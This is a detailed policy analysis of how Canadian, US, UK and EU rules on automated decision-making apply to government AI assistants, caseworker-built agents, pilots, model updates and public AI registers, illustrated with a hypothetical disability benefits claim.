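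The number of approvals does not change the result under Canada's test, because the agent assists judgement no matter how often it pauses for approval. The AI Act's classification does not change either, because the agent's purpose is the same with eight approvals as with none.

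## Where one system ends and another begins

The tests so far assume that an official can identify a system and ask what it does. That is easy with the fraud model, which has a name, a launch date, a maintenance team and one job. An office assistant such as Microsoft Copilot, which uses a large language model to respond to whatever staff type into it, has hundreds of jobs. One caseworker asks it to shorten a letter, and another asks it which claimants look dishonest. An agent that an official builds in an afternoon may have only one job, but perhaps nobody else in the department knows it exists.

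A department has to know what a rule counts before it can tell whether the rule applies, and the four jurisdictions count different things.

### Four units

Canada's directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department has in production and uses for an administrative decision or a related assessment. American agencies list each use of AI as a separate use case, so one product can have many entries. OMB's 2024 memorandum applied its duties only to the AI functions within a larger system. The UK's transparency standard applies to individual algorithmic tools, each of which helps with a specific problem. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and classifies each by the purpose its provider intended.

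| Rule | Unit | Fraud model | Office assistant | Agent built by a caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | System in production | One system | In production as an office tool, but nobody launches it as a decision system | In production from the first real claim |
| US inventories | Use case | One use | One entry for the product, or one for each job | A new use, if somebody reports it |
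| UK transparency standard | Algorithmic tool | One tool | Solves no specific problem until someone gives it one | One tool |
| EU AI Act | AI system with an intended purpose | One system | Depends on how the vendor describes it | One system, whose purpose the department sets |

The American approach of listing each use separately suits an AI assistant best, because the same product can be harmless in one use and high-impact in another. But it works only if the people who compile the inventory know about each use. The EU's AI Act instead starts with the purpose the seller states for the product.

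### What the provider says a system is for

Under the EU AI Act, a language model becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds an interface or other components. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the ordinary rules cover it and the Act needs no separate category. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

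The next step under the Act is to identify the system's intended purpose, which it defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. For the fraud model, those documents all describe fraud scoring. The definition excludes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is predictable use outside the intended purpose.

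An AI assistant's documentation might mention no particular task, or every task, and lawyers disagreed about the legal consequences. Before the Commission published its draft guidelines, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance argued, according to CEE Legal Matters, that providers could say they had not designed their system for a high-risk use, which is different from failing to prevent one. On that reading, most of the responsibility would shift to the customer.

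The European Commission took a stricter position in May 2026. If a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose. The whole system then counts as high-risk, especially where its capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

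A hypothetical vendor advertises an assistant "for every task in your organisation", and its demonstration video shows a manager comparing job applicants, but its terms of service forbid use in hiring and benefits decisions. A second hypothetical vendor sells its assistant for drafting and document search, and its website, manual and contract all tell customers not to use it to evaluate individuals. Under the Commission's draft, the first assistant is high-risk and the second probably is not, even if both run on the same model.

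The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) calls this in effect a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and notes that many providers advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. The software industry lobby BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) argues that the Commission's approach would "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. BSA wants the Commission to accept a contract or usage policy that excludes high-risk uses, and to give examples of adequate limits.

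BSA's first claim goes too far, since a vendor can still sell a general assistant if it sincerely rules out the listed uses everywhere. BSA's request for examples is fair, because the Commission explains at length how an exclusion can fail but gives no example of one that works. The Commission's reasoning is also awkward where it uses foreseeability to establish what a provider intended, because the Act treats some foreseeable uses as misuse. This reasoning is easier to defend for a vendor that has excluded nothing, since few uses of a product sold for all purposes would count as misuse.

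The Commission's guidelines are not final, and even the final text will not bind the courts. When the consultation closed on 23 July, business groups were warning that the draft might put too many systems in the high-risk category, as Borak (2026) reported. CDT Europe, a digital rights group, also asked for changes and warned that several examples could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. In September the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a checklist on its help site, still referred readers to the draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the target for adoption, and as of early December the draft still appears to be the only version.

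### When the department becomes the provider

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer, and a benefits department is normally just that. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system stays high-risk;
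- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, write technical documentation, test accuracy, keep a quality management system and register the product in an EU database. It also has to complete a conformity assessment before launch, which it carries out itself for a benefits system.

If the department buys the second vendor's drafting and document-search assistant and then tells caseworkers to rank disability claims with it, the department gives the assistant a new, high-risk purpose and so becomes its provider. Normally the original vendor would have to supply the information and technical access that the new provider needs. But Article 25 releases the vendor from that duty if it clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk, and the department would then have to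 document and test a model it cannot inspect, with no right to the vendor's help.

By contrast, on the Commission's reading, the first vendor's assistant was already high-risk when the department bought it, so ranking claims does not change its purpose. The vendor remains the provider, and the department has only a deployer's duties, which include following the instructions for use, assigning trained people to oversee the system, and telling claimants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them.

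So responsibility for the same act by the same department depends on what the vendor's brochure says. DLA Piper reads the draft as largely confirming that whoever directs a high-risk use carries the burden, and also writes that the user, rather than the vendor, defines a general system's intended purpose. That reading fits the second vendor's assistant but fits the first vendor's poorly, because the Act lets the provider define the purpose.

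BSA wants a simpler rule, under which any customer that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use has changed the system's purpose and is responsible for it. It argues that vendors may neither see nor control what customers do. This is true of a caseworker's prompt, but a vendor controls its own advertising, and one that promotes its assistant for sorting applicants can expect customers to use it that way. BSA's rule would also give small public bodies a provider's duties for products they bought in good faith for their advertised use.

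It is also unclear what counts as changing a system's purpose. A manager's instruction to rank claims clearly counts, but a single caseworker who tries it once, against the department's policy, looks more like someone misusing a product than an organisation redefining it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, but departments have little guidance until it publishes them.

### Linked systems

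The agent in the disability claim uses a fraud model and a rule engine, and the department may have bought the three from different companies. The European Commission's draft treats several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a larger one and together materially influence a decision about a person. It extends this to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

For example, the Commission lists a tool that summarises medical reports as exempt from the high-risk category, under the filter for minor tasks, as long as the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The Commission is more lenient here than in its general remarks on preparatory work, where it treats any evaluation of a specific case as decisive. If the department then connects the summariser to the agent, and the agent uses the summary to draft a refusal, the summariser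 loses its exemption because the summary feeds into the decision, even though the summariser's code has not changed.

The Commission's draft keeps the exemption from high-risk status for procedural or preparatory functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into outputs that influence the individual case. A tool that only tells staff which office should handle a claim falls outside the benefits category. But the draft is inconsistent about agents. One passage counts linked actions together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Another denies the exemption to a system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without that condition. Read literally, the second passage would make even a duplicate-file checker high-risk once an agent in a benefits office calls it. The first passage is more sensible, and BSA has asked the Commission to revise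 the second.

The income-limit engine is probably not AI, so the Act would not cover it if it ran alone. Inside the agent, it is one of the tools that produce the result, so a provider could hardly test whether the agent reaches correct outcomes without including it.

The Commission's examples of chatbots for case handlers are harder to apply to general office assistants. A chatbot that answers factual questions about an applicant, such as the person's age, can be exempt if the case handler must review its answers. A chatbot that answers legal questions tailored to the applicant's case is high-risk, because its answers materially influence the decision. This distinction works when the chatbots are separate products, but a caseworker can ask a general assistant how old an applicant is and then whether her one-off insurance payment counts as income. The first question belongs to an exempt system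 and the second to a high-risk one, and the Act has no way to classify parts of a conversation separately.

### Office assistants outside the EU

Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, which first required American agencies to list their AI uses, excluded AI embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors and map navigation systems. Congress kept this exclusion in nearly the same words when it put the inventories into law in 2022. At that time, the AI in a word processor mostly corrected spelling and suggested the next few words. The same program may now include an assistant that can read forty claims and put them in order.

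In its 2024 memorandum on buying AI, OMB told agencies to identify common commercial products with AI built in by considering whether companies sell the product widely to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor with a built-in assistant meets both criteria, while a stand-alone chatbot fails the second because AI is its main purpose. A caseworker could type the same request into either and get the same ranking.

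In practice, agencies have included assistants in their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, has listed commercial text-generating chatbots as a single entry. Readers of such an entry learn that staff have a chatbot, but would not learn that one office uses it to rank claims. The form for the 2024 inventories asked whether a use matched any on a list of routine commercial uses, such as summarising a long report.

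An agency whose staff used a word processor's assistant to decide benefit claims could not safely rely on the exclusion, because the principal basis test applies to the output, whatever kind of program produced it.

Canada treats enabling an AI product separately from using it for decisions. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* links to a notice on how departments configure and enable Copilot for Work, and separately to the guide on the scope of the automated decision directive. An IT team can follow the notice and switch Copilot on for everyone without having to consider the directive, since nobody is using Copilot for decisions yet. However, the first version of the government's guide to generative AI, from 2023, warned that such tools may not be suitable for administrative decisions.

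The UK's transparency policy makes much the same distinction. It requires no record for a tool that summarises meetings but does require one for a tool that summarises public submissions, and the same product could do both. A department that used Copilot on the submissions would presumably have to publish a record of that use, describing it as if it were a separate tool.

### Forty claims on a Monday morning

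In a hypothetical case, a department has approved an AI office assistant for drafting, searching and summarising. Its security team has checked where the data goes, but no one has assessed the assistant as a decision tool because no one proposed using it as one. A caseworker who has 40 disability claims and time for ten a day then asks the assistant to put the claims most likely to qualify first.

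The woman with the back injury applied first, so a caseworker going in order of arrival would open her file that morning. The assistant takes her income to be 1,950 and ranks her 31st. Ten new claims arrive each day, and when the caseworker reruns the ranking each morning, eight of them usually land above hers. The number ahead of her falls by only two a day, so the caseworker reaches her file on the twelfth working day.

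The assistant has reordered a queue, so Canada's directive covers the ranking and the UK policy probably requires a record. The result under American policy depends on how much the delay harms her. The ranking also matches one of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system, which assesses applications for income support and prioritises them when processing capacity is short. It is harder to say who should have noticed the reordering.

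The vendor could not see the prompt, but it might have foreseen the use. If its marketing encouraged that use, the Commission's draft would make the vendor responsible in advance.

The security team checked what it was supposed to check. None of the four sets of rules requires the people who approve an office product to list the decisions staff might make with it.

In Canada, the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme has the clearest duty. Under the directive's 2023 text, this official must complete an impact assessment before a system goes into production and update it when the system's functions or scope change. The assistant had no earlier assessment to update, so the department was in breach from Monday morning, and the official responsible for complying had no way to know. An American agency might find out at its next annual inventory, if the person compiling it asks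 the right office and the caseworker thinks the ranking is worth mentioning.

As a deployer, the department will have duties in the EU from 2 December 2027, but these also depend on the vendor. If the assistant counts as high-risk, the department must assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, adds that a deployer must update the assessment when it "considers" that one of the listed elements has changed. A department that has never heard of the Monday rankings will not make that judgment. If the vendor consistently excluded such uses, the assistant is not high-risk, and the department does not have to do an assessment until the ranking makes it a provider. By then it has missed every duty that a provider must meet before launch.

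**The caseworker** is the only person who knew. The rules on automated decisions place duties on departments, senior officials and vendors, but none on the caseworker. Data protection law is stricter. Article 29 of the GDPR and its UK counterpart allow staff to process personal data only on their employer's instructions. The employer must also assess processing that is likely to be high-risk before it starts. If the department approved the assistant for drafting, searching and summarising, the caseworker went beyond its instructions. If the approval just said "use it responsibly", the department is at fault. These duties are already in force, so in December 2026 they give the woman more protection than the AI Act does.

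### The agent built on Monday afternoon

The ranking saves time, so the caseworker automates it. Office suites now include tools that turn written instructions into an agent. The caseworker writes two paragraphs about which claims to put first, connects the claims folder, sets the agent to run at seven each morning and shares it with eleven colleagues.

The agent is easier to classify than the conversation was, because it has a fixed job set out in written instructions. Under the AI Act, a public body that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use is the provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, the department would therefore be the provider of the agent, whatever the vendor's materials say about the underlying assistant. The agent's intended purpose would be the one described in the caseworker's two paragraphs. Few regulators would be convinced by the objection that the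 department never authorised the agent, after twelve people had worked through claims in the agent's order for some weeks.

In Canada, the agent counts as being in production because it sorts real claims. But it skipped the planning stage, when someone would normally ask whether the directive requires an impact assessment. The caseworker needed neither the months nor the budget that a conventional system takes, either of which would have given someone a reason to ask.

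The agent will also change. A colleague may add the fraud model to its tools in March, and in May someone may let it send letters requesting new medical reports. The AI Act treats a change as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. That test is hard to apply to an agent that had no original assessment. It is probably most practical to assess the agent as a new system whenever it gains a tool that affects claimants, although the guidance does not state this explicitly. At a meeting on 16 November, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission outside advice, discussed agents as a possible subject for its work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

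### Could anyone register all this?

Officials who run government AI assistant programmes would say that nobody could complete an impact assessment for every request that ranks or assesses a claimant. In a trial that began in late 2024, the UK government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants. A department with a fifth of that number would have 4,000 users. If each typed ten requests a day and one request in 2,000 ranked or assessed a claimant, the department would have 20 such requests a day, or 4,400 in a working year of 220 days. Completing Canada's 106-question impact questionnaire for each one would mean answering 466,400 questions a year, and nobody would read the answers. Caseworkers would also stop admitting that they use the assistant.

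The calculation is correct, but it should count practices. Twelve caseworkers who rank claims every morning share one practice, which one assessment would cover. The American concept of a use case fits here, provided that agencies list what an assistant does for each programme rather than listing the product once. A one-off request is harder to classify. A sensible test might be whether staff repeat or share it. That test would cover the ranking from its second day and the agent from its first.

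Departments also do not need to register a use that they forbid. They could approve the assistant for a short list of tasks and rule out scoring, ranking or recommending anything about a named person until someone has assessed that use. This is the approach that the Commission's draft sets out for vendors, applied within a department. Some caseworkers would lose a tool that helps them, and the ban would soon have little effect if nobody checked that staff were following it.

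Checking is feasible because the department often has access to the logs that the vendor cannot use. Random sampling would be a poor method. With one problem request in 2,000, a reviewer who reads 200 requests a week would find one about every ten weeks. Reading only requests that involve a claim file would work better. If one request in 20 does, that leaves 2,000 a day, of which 20, or 1%, are problem requests, and the same reviewer would find about two a week. The logs contain claimants' medical details and a record of what each employee typed, so the department would need a lawful basis for reading them and should tell staff that it reads them.

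The obvious place to ask about an agent is the software used to build it. Before an official can share an agent with colleagues or connect it to a claims folder, the software could require the official to say whether it will sort, score or draft outcomes for individual people. If so, the agent would go to whoever handles the department's impact assessments. Some officials would answer carelessly, but the department would at least have a list of its agents with a name beside each.

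## Exemptions by institution, date and stage of use

Suppose one agent on the department's list refuses disability claims without any caseworker looking at them. The agent meets every test described so far. It may still fall outside the rules because of which body runs it, how old it is or whether officials call it a trial, though none of these changes how a refusal affects the claimant.

### Which bodies have to comply

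Canada's directive binds the departments listed in three schedules of the Financial Administration Act, about 97 federal institutions by the Government of Canada's count. It does not cover provinces or cities. The Canada Revenue Agency, whose chatbot did badly in the Auditor General's test, is also exempt because of the statute that created it.

That gap affects disability claims. To get the federal Canada Disability Benefit, a person must first be approved for the disability tax credit, and the revenue agency decides whether the medical evidence is good enough. Employment and Social Development Canada then handles the benefit claim. The directive covers software that helps with the claim but not software that weighs the medical evidence, although wrongly rejecting that evidence also ends the claim.

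The directive very probably stopped excluding agents of Parliament in 2025. These are officers, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, who report to Parliament and not to a minister. The 2023 text excluded seven of their offices by name, and in autumn 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed deleting that exclusion. The June 2024 edition of the Government of Canada's scope guide still mentions it, but the edition dated 24 June 2025, the day the directive was amended, does not. The government's summary of the amendment does not mention the exclusion. The figure of 97 is the same in both editions of the guide because it counts every institution in the schedules, including these offices.

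Under the 2023 text, bodies that the directive did not cover could also join by agreement, so each could choose whether the directive would restrict its software.

In the UK, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* puts into effect the duty to publish a record, which was announced in February 2024. The duty covers government departments and arm's-length bodies (public agencies with some independence from ministers) that deliver services to the public or deal with it directly. Local councils and police forces don't have to publish records, though a few forces have. Yet councils decide on social care and help with council tax, and police forces use software to estimate who may reoffend.

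Data protection law covers more of the public sector, including councils, which must follow the same rules on solely automated decisions as departments. Police forces follow a parallel set of rules for law enforcement, which the 2025 Act also rewrote. Those rules let police withhold the usual safeguards where, for example, telling a suspect about the decision would damage an investigation, as long as a person reconsiders the decision soon afterwards.

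OMB's memorandum binds federal agencies, but states run Medicaid and food assistance, so the memorandum usually doesn't cover an AI agent that denies someone food assistance. For federal disability benefits, state offices make the medical decisions on behalf of the Social Security Administration. The memorandum probably covers an AI agent in one of those offices, because it extends to AI used on behalf of a federal agency.

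The EU's AI Act applies to both village councils and ministries when they use a high-risk system, and it does not list the institutions it covers. It also applies to providers based outside the EU, under Article 2 as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### National security

All four jurisdictions have a national security exemption, but they apply it to different things. In Canada it applies to a class of system. The directive's 2021 text itself excluded national security systems (Government of Canada, 2021), and the exclusion is now in the broader Policy on Service and Digital. The scope guide describes these systems as a wide category with varying levels of risk. It asks departments to meet as many of the directive's requirements as they can without harming security, and suggests that some could still publish an impact assessment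 because the questionnaire avoids sensitive detail.

OMB's memorandum exempts AI used as a component of a national security system. The statutory definition of such a system covers intelligence work, weapons and the command of forces. A system that does routine work such as payroll or personnel management does not qualify merely because a military mission depends on it. Hiring software at the Pentagon can therefore be high-impact AI.

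The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. The GDPR does not apply to national security work, since that lies outside the scope of EU law.

The exemptions in the UK's transparency policy apply more to information than to systems. They broadly follow those in the Freedom of Information Act, so a department may be able to publish a record with some fields left out. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, an organisation can set aside many duties, including those on automated decisions, when national security requires it. A minister's certificate counts as conclusive evidence that it does. A separate part of the Act covers the intelligence services.

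A border agency could use one model both to match visa applicants against intelligence files and to estimate who will overstay. The overstay estimate would keep the system within the scope of the AI Act, because the system's purpose would not be exclusively national security. In Canada, officials could class the whole system as a national security system, and applicants would then depend on the department choosing to follow the guide.

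### Systems that were there first

Canada's directive applies to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Older systems have no deadline to comply, so a fraud model that went live in March 2020 and never changed much would stay outside the directive indefinitely. Later revisions kept this cut-off, though the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text gave systems already in scope extra time to meet new duties on explanation, bias testing, data governance and peer review.

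Chinook, the immigration department's spreadsheet tool, dates from March 2018, so the directive does not cover its original version. The directive applies if the department has since modified the tool significantly, which under the guide includes extending a system to new groups of clients or upgrading its analytical functions. Adding the risk indicators after April 2020 would probably qualify as a significant modification.

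The age of the software does not matter under the American memorandum, which covers both old and new AI, or under data protection law, which applies based on when the decision was made.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for listed uses such as benefits from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028. The delay came because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. According to the European Parliament briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

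The high-risk duties generally apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Systems intended for public authorities also have a final deadline, which is 2 August 2030 in the amended wording reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

A department that launches its claims agent in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, while one that launches the same agent in January 2028 must comply from the first day. At 200 claims a day and 220 working days a year, the early department would handle about 117,000 claims without the high-risk duties in the 32 months between the two deadlines, although data protection law would still apply. This gives departments an incentive to launch early.

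The 2026 regulation makes the advantage larger for products with many customers. Under its preamble, the relevant date is when the provider first sold or deployed a unit of the same "type and model", and later units share the extra time as long as the design stays the same. A benefits office could apparently buy an agent in 2029, from a line that first went on sale in 2027, and have no obligations under the high-risk rules until August 2030. This is sensible for manufacturers, who would otherwise have to certify identical goods in two different ways, but it means the law can treat a new system in a claimant's benefits office as an old one.

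### Trials on real people

If the department tries its agent on 10 of the 200 claims that arrive each day, the agent will handle claims from 1,100 people over six months, or 110 working days.

In Canada, the directive protects all 1,100. The scope guide treats a small-scale pilot, including beta testing, as production if its outputs contribute to decisions that affect some clients. The department must therefore publish an impact assessment before the pilot starts. The guide excludes research and experiments so that the duties do not burden researchers or discourage them from exploring the technology.

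OMB's memorandum is more permissive, allowing American agencies to pilot a high-impact use without the usual safeguards if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. The agency should also let people choose whether to take part where possible, and apply the safeguards where practicable. The memorandum sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, and a pilot covering 1% of claimants at an agency with five million would include 50,000 people.

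There is a good argument for exempting pilots, because an agency cannot fully assess the effects of an AI agent it has never run, and a small trial may reveal faults that a questionnaire would miss. But people in the pilot are subject to the system when it is least tested. That trade-off is reasonable if they can really decline to take part, but a claimant who needs the money this month may not feel able to.

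A chief AI officer can also waive individual safeguards outside a pilot. The officer must find in writing that a safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably hinder critical operations. The agency reports the waiver to OMB and publishes a summary. Canada has a similar process, in which the responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer approve a request before it goes to a government-wide architecture review board.

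The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system's launch, but not testing in real-world conditions. For listed high-risk uses, Article 60 requires a regulator to approve the test plan and limits the test to six months, with one extension of up to six more. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. Outside some policing cases, the people involved must also give informed consent, so the woman with the back injury would have to agree before the agent worked on her claim.

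The 2026 regulation extended this kind of testing to AI in regulated products. It also lets a provider include its test plan in the plan for a regulatory sandbox, a testing scheme that a regulator supervises. Each member state should have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027. Until December 2027, though, a department that wants to deploy quickly has little reason to test this way, since it can put the agent into full service without meeting the high-risk duties.

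Data protection law in the EU and the UK has no exception for pilots. The UK's transparency standard lets a department select "beta/pilot" as a tool's phase, so the department can create a record before the tool is finished.

A department can avoid most of these questions with a shadow run, in which the agent processes live claims while caseworkers decide them without seeing its output. The 2024 edition of Canada's guide defined production as performing the intended purpose "on client information in the real world", which a shadow run arguably does. The 2025 edition is clearer, because its test is whether the system is in use and has impacts on real clients, and a shadow run has none. Privacy rules still apply, since the agent reads real medical files. The exemption ends once a caseworker sees the agent's answer before deciding.

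### When an old system changes

The date rules depend on knowing when a changed system counts as new. Canada's scope guide treats a system as new when a change to its scope or functionality could affect the decision. Such a change brings software from before April 2020 under the directive for the first time and requires a new impact assessment for software already in scope.

The table applies the guide to five changes. It also covers whether each change would end the extra time that the AI Act gives a system in service before 2 December 2027. The Act's preamble treats a significant change in design as equivalent to a substantial modification. Neither the guide nor the Act mentions agents, so the last two rows in particular are interpretations.

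| Change | Significant modification in Canada? | Ends the extra time under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch, or the same software on another host | No | No |
| Fraud model retrained on newer cases | No, if its capability stays much the same | Probably not |
| Fraud model used for another benefit | Yes | Depends on the purpose the provider stated |
| Agent added that acts on an old rule engine's results | Yes for the process; the engine's own code is unchanged | Probably, if the two now serve a high-risk purpose together |
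| Supplier replaces the agent's language model | Depends on what the new model does differently | Probably, if the change affects compliance |

When a department adds an agent to an eligibility engine from 2012, the agent needs an assessment because it is new. The guide's reference to functionality that "could impact the decision" supports assessing the engine with it, even though nobody has edited the engine. Until now, a caseworker saw the engine's result and could notice that the figure of 1,950 included a one-off insurance payment. If the agent turns the same result straight into a refusal letter, no caseworker can catch the engine's mistake before the claimant is refused. An assessment of the agent alone would miss this fault, which is the one most likely to hurt this claimant.

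Replacing an agent's language model is harder to classify. The guide exempts retraining that does not significantly affect a system's "analytical capabilities or functioning", and treats an upgrade of those capabilities as significant. This rule works for a fraud model that department staff retrain each year on the latest cases, because they know what they changed and can compare the new weights with the old. But an agent usually runs on a model that a supplier hosts and replaces on its own schedule. The supplier will describe nearly every release as more capable, so on a literal reading nearly every release is an upgrade and is not exempt. If releases were monthly, the department would answer the 106 questions in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment twelve times a year, mostly with the same answers.

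The opposite reading, under which officials compare each release only with the one before it, is worse. Suppose each monthly release changes the outcome of 1% of claims at random. After twelve releases, about 11% of claims would come out differently than under the version the department assessed, but officials would never find a significant modification because each release changes so few outcomes.

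A model's general capability is also a poor guide to how well it will do one office's work. A new model may do better on almost everything and still start counting insurance payments as income. To check for such errors, the department can keep a few hundred old claims with known correct outcomes, run them through the new version and compare the results with those of the last version it *assessed*. The guide sets no threshold, so the department would have to choose one, and should do so before it sees the results.

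All of this assumes that the department knows the model has changed, but a supplier may deliver a new model along with security fixes, under the same product name. The 2023 text of Canada's directive partly addressed this by requiring departments to obtain every released version of proprietary components in an automated decision system. Departments can do that for a fraud model delivered as a file, but suppliers of hosted language models seldom hand over the model. A contract can at least require the supplier to give notice of a change and keep the old version available long enough for a comparison.

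Under the AI Act, a system whose model is replaced often may lose its extra time to comply before August 2030. A provider can keep a replacement from counting as a substantial modification by planning for it in the original conformity assessment, but a system from before December 2027 may never have had one. The question would then be whether the new model affects compliance with requirements the system has never had to meet. A predictive model can run unchanged for three years, but suppliers often retire hosted language models sooner. An agent that a department launches in November 2027 may therefore lose its extra time well before August 2030, on a date the supplier chooses.

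## What public registers and inventories list

Several governments publish lists of the algorithmic systems they use. These lists show how officials apply the definitions to real software, but a system can be missing because it falls outside the definition, as an income-limit engine does under the American one. It may also be missing because the rule exempts it, as Canada's directive exempts everything at the Canada Revenue Agency, or because nobody reported it even though the rule covers it.

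Legislators can widen a definition or remove an exemption, but neither helps when a department misread, ignored or never noticed a rule that already covered its system. Readers usually cannot tell from the list alone whether a system fell outside the rule or the department failed to apply it. California is an exception because its agencies applied the same definition twice and gave very different answers.

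### California: same definition, different answers

A California law signed in October 2023 requires the state's technology department to report every year on the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or buy. The law defines an automated decision system as a computational process derived from AI, machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics. The process must issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" that assists or replaces a discretionary human decision, and it must materially affect people. The definition excludes calculators, databases and spam filters, among other tools. A system is high-risk if the decisions it assists or replaces have a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on someone's housing, job, credit or health care.

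California's definition combines tests like Canada's "assists or replaces" test and the GDPR's test of effects, and adds a technology test that neither has. The first report under the law, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), covered 204 agencies. Of these, 198 replied, and none declared a high-risk system.

The claim that the state had no such systems was hard to believe. CalMatters (2025), a California politics news site, pointed out that the corrections department scores most prisoners on their risk of reoffending. The employment department had also used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters to pause unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 holidays, and about 600,000 of those claims turned out to be legitimate. In 2025 the department would not say whether it still used the software.

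The definition explicitly names scores, so the remaining explanation was that agencies read it narrowly. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies were responsible for interpreting the law and that the technology department knew only what they reported. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* refers agencies that need help with the law to their own lawyers. It does give worked examples, including a system that recommends whether to approve or deny a benefit, where staff rely on the recommendation.

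The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), published in June, resolved much of the argument. This time the department surveyed 182 agencies, of which 175 answered and seven had an exception. Four agencies reported eight systems, and six of those were in use:

- The corrections department uses COMPAS, which assesses prisoners' needs and recommends a rehabilitation plan, a second tool that predicts reoffending from age, gender and criminal record, and a third that recommends how to respond to parole violations.
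- California State University uses Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in remote exams, and Turnitin's detector for essays written by AI.
- The employment department uses Thomson Reuters software that sorts unemployment claims by fraud risk.

The other two were an image checker for cannabis packaging, still in development, and a customised chatbot for screening job applications, which the university had dropped.

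The law's wording was the same for both reports. State regulations require the corrections department to use COMPAS and the reoffending score, and the department has used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). For at least those two systems, the empty 2025 list reflected a failure to report, not a gap in the definition. Neither official report explains whether the department misread the law or did not look for systems to report.

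### What California's second list still leaves out

The California Department of Technology credits the longer list to a more thorough review, including meetings with agencies, CalMatters reported. But the steps it describes begin with agencies that had already called a system high-risk. Officials questioned those agencies, and six of them withdrew seven systems. Agencies that answered "none" could submit a supplementary response, but apparently nobody interviewed them. This kind of check is good at removing systems that don't belong on the list but poor at finding systems that agencies left out.

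Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. Two systems supported general transport research, one was a cybersecurity tool, and one was a camera system with its automated features switched off. The most revealing withdrawal is a funding portal at the state's health care access department, which the agency removed because it determines eligibility without machine learning, statistics, AI or data analytics. That sounds like a rule engine. If so, the definition excludes the portal however many applicants it turns away.

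The technology department also asked whether an output was simplified and "used for immediate decision making", or more complex and part of a fuller review. The law does not require immediacy. Applied strictly, the test would cover the ranking of forty claims, a highly simplified output, but exclude an agent's half-page summary of the disability claim, because a summary is more complex than a score and the caseworker is supposed to read further. The department does not seem to have applied the test strictly, because the unemployment fraud software stayed on the list even though the employment department describes its output as one of many factors that staff review.

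Several newer tools are missing from the list. CalMatters names generative AI pilots that help businesses with taxes and assist staff who work on homelessness, and an assistant called Poppy, which drafts documents, researches policy and lets employees build their own AI tools. Drafting is probably outside the definition, but a tool that an employee built with Poppy to rank claims would fall within it. The technology department would learn of that tool only if the employee's agency knew about it. The state also has a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, but the technology department refused to release it to CalMatters on security grounds.

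### Canada: 409 systems and a few dozen assessments at most

Canada publishes two kinds of record, of very different sizes. The federal AI Register launched with 409 systems. It appeared on 28 November 2025 and covered 42 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Departments must also publish Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the directive. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 of these in August 2024.

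Departments have published more assessments since then. The Government of Canada's open data portal lists one that the immigration department added in November 2025 for a model that helps assess study permit extensions. Another, for a virtual assistant that handles pay questions, followed in March 2026. There seems to be no newer published total, but even if the number had doubled to 44, there would be only about one assessment for every nine systems on the register.

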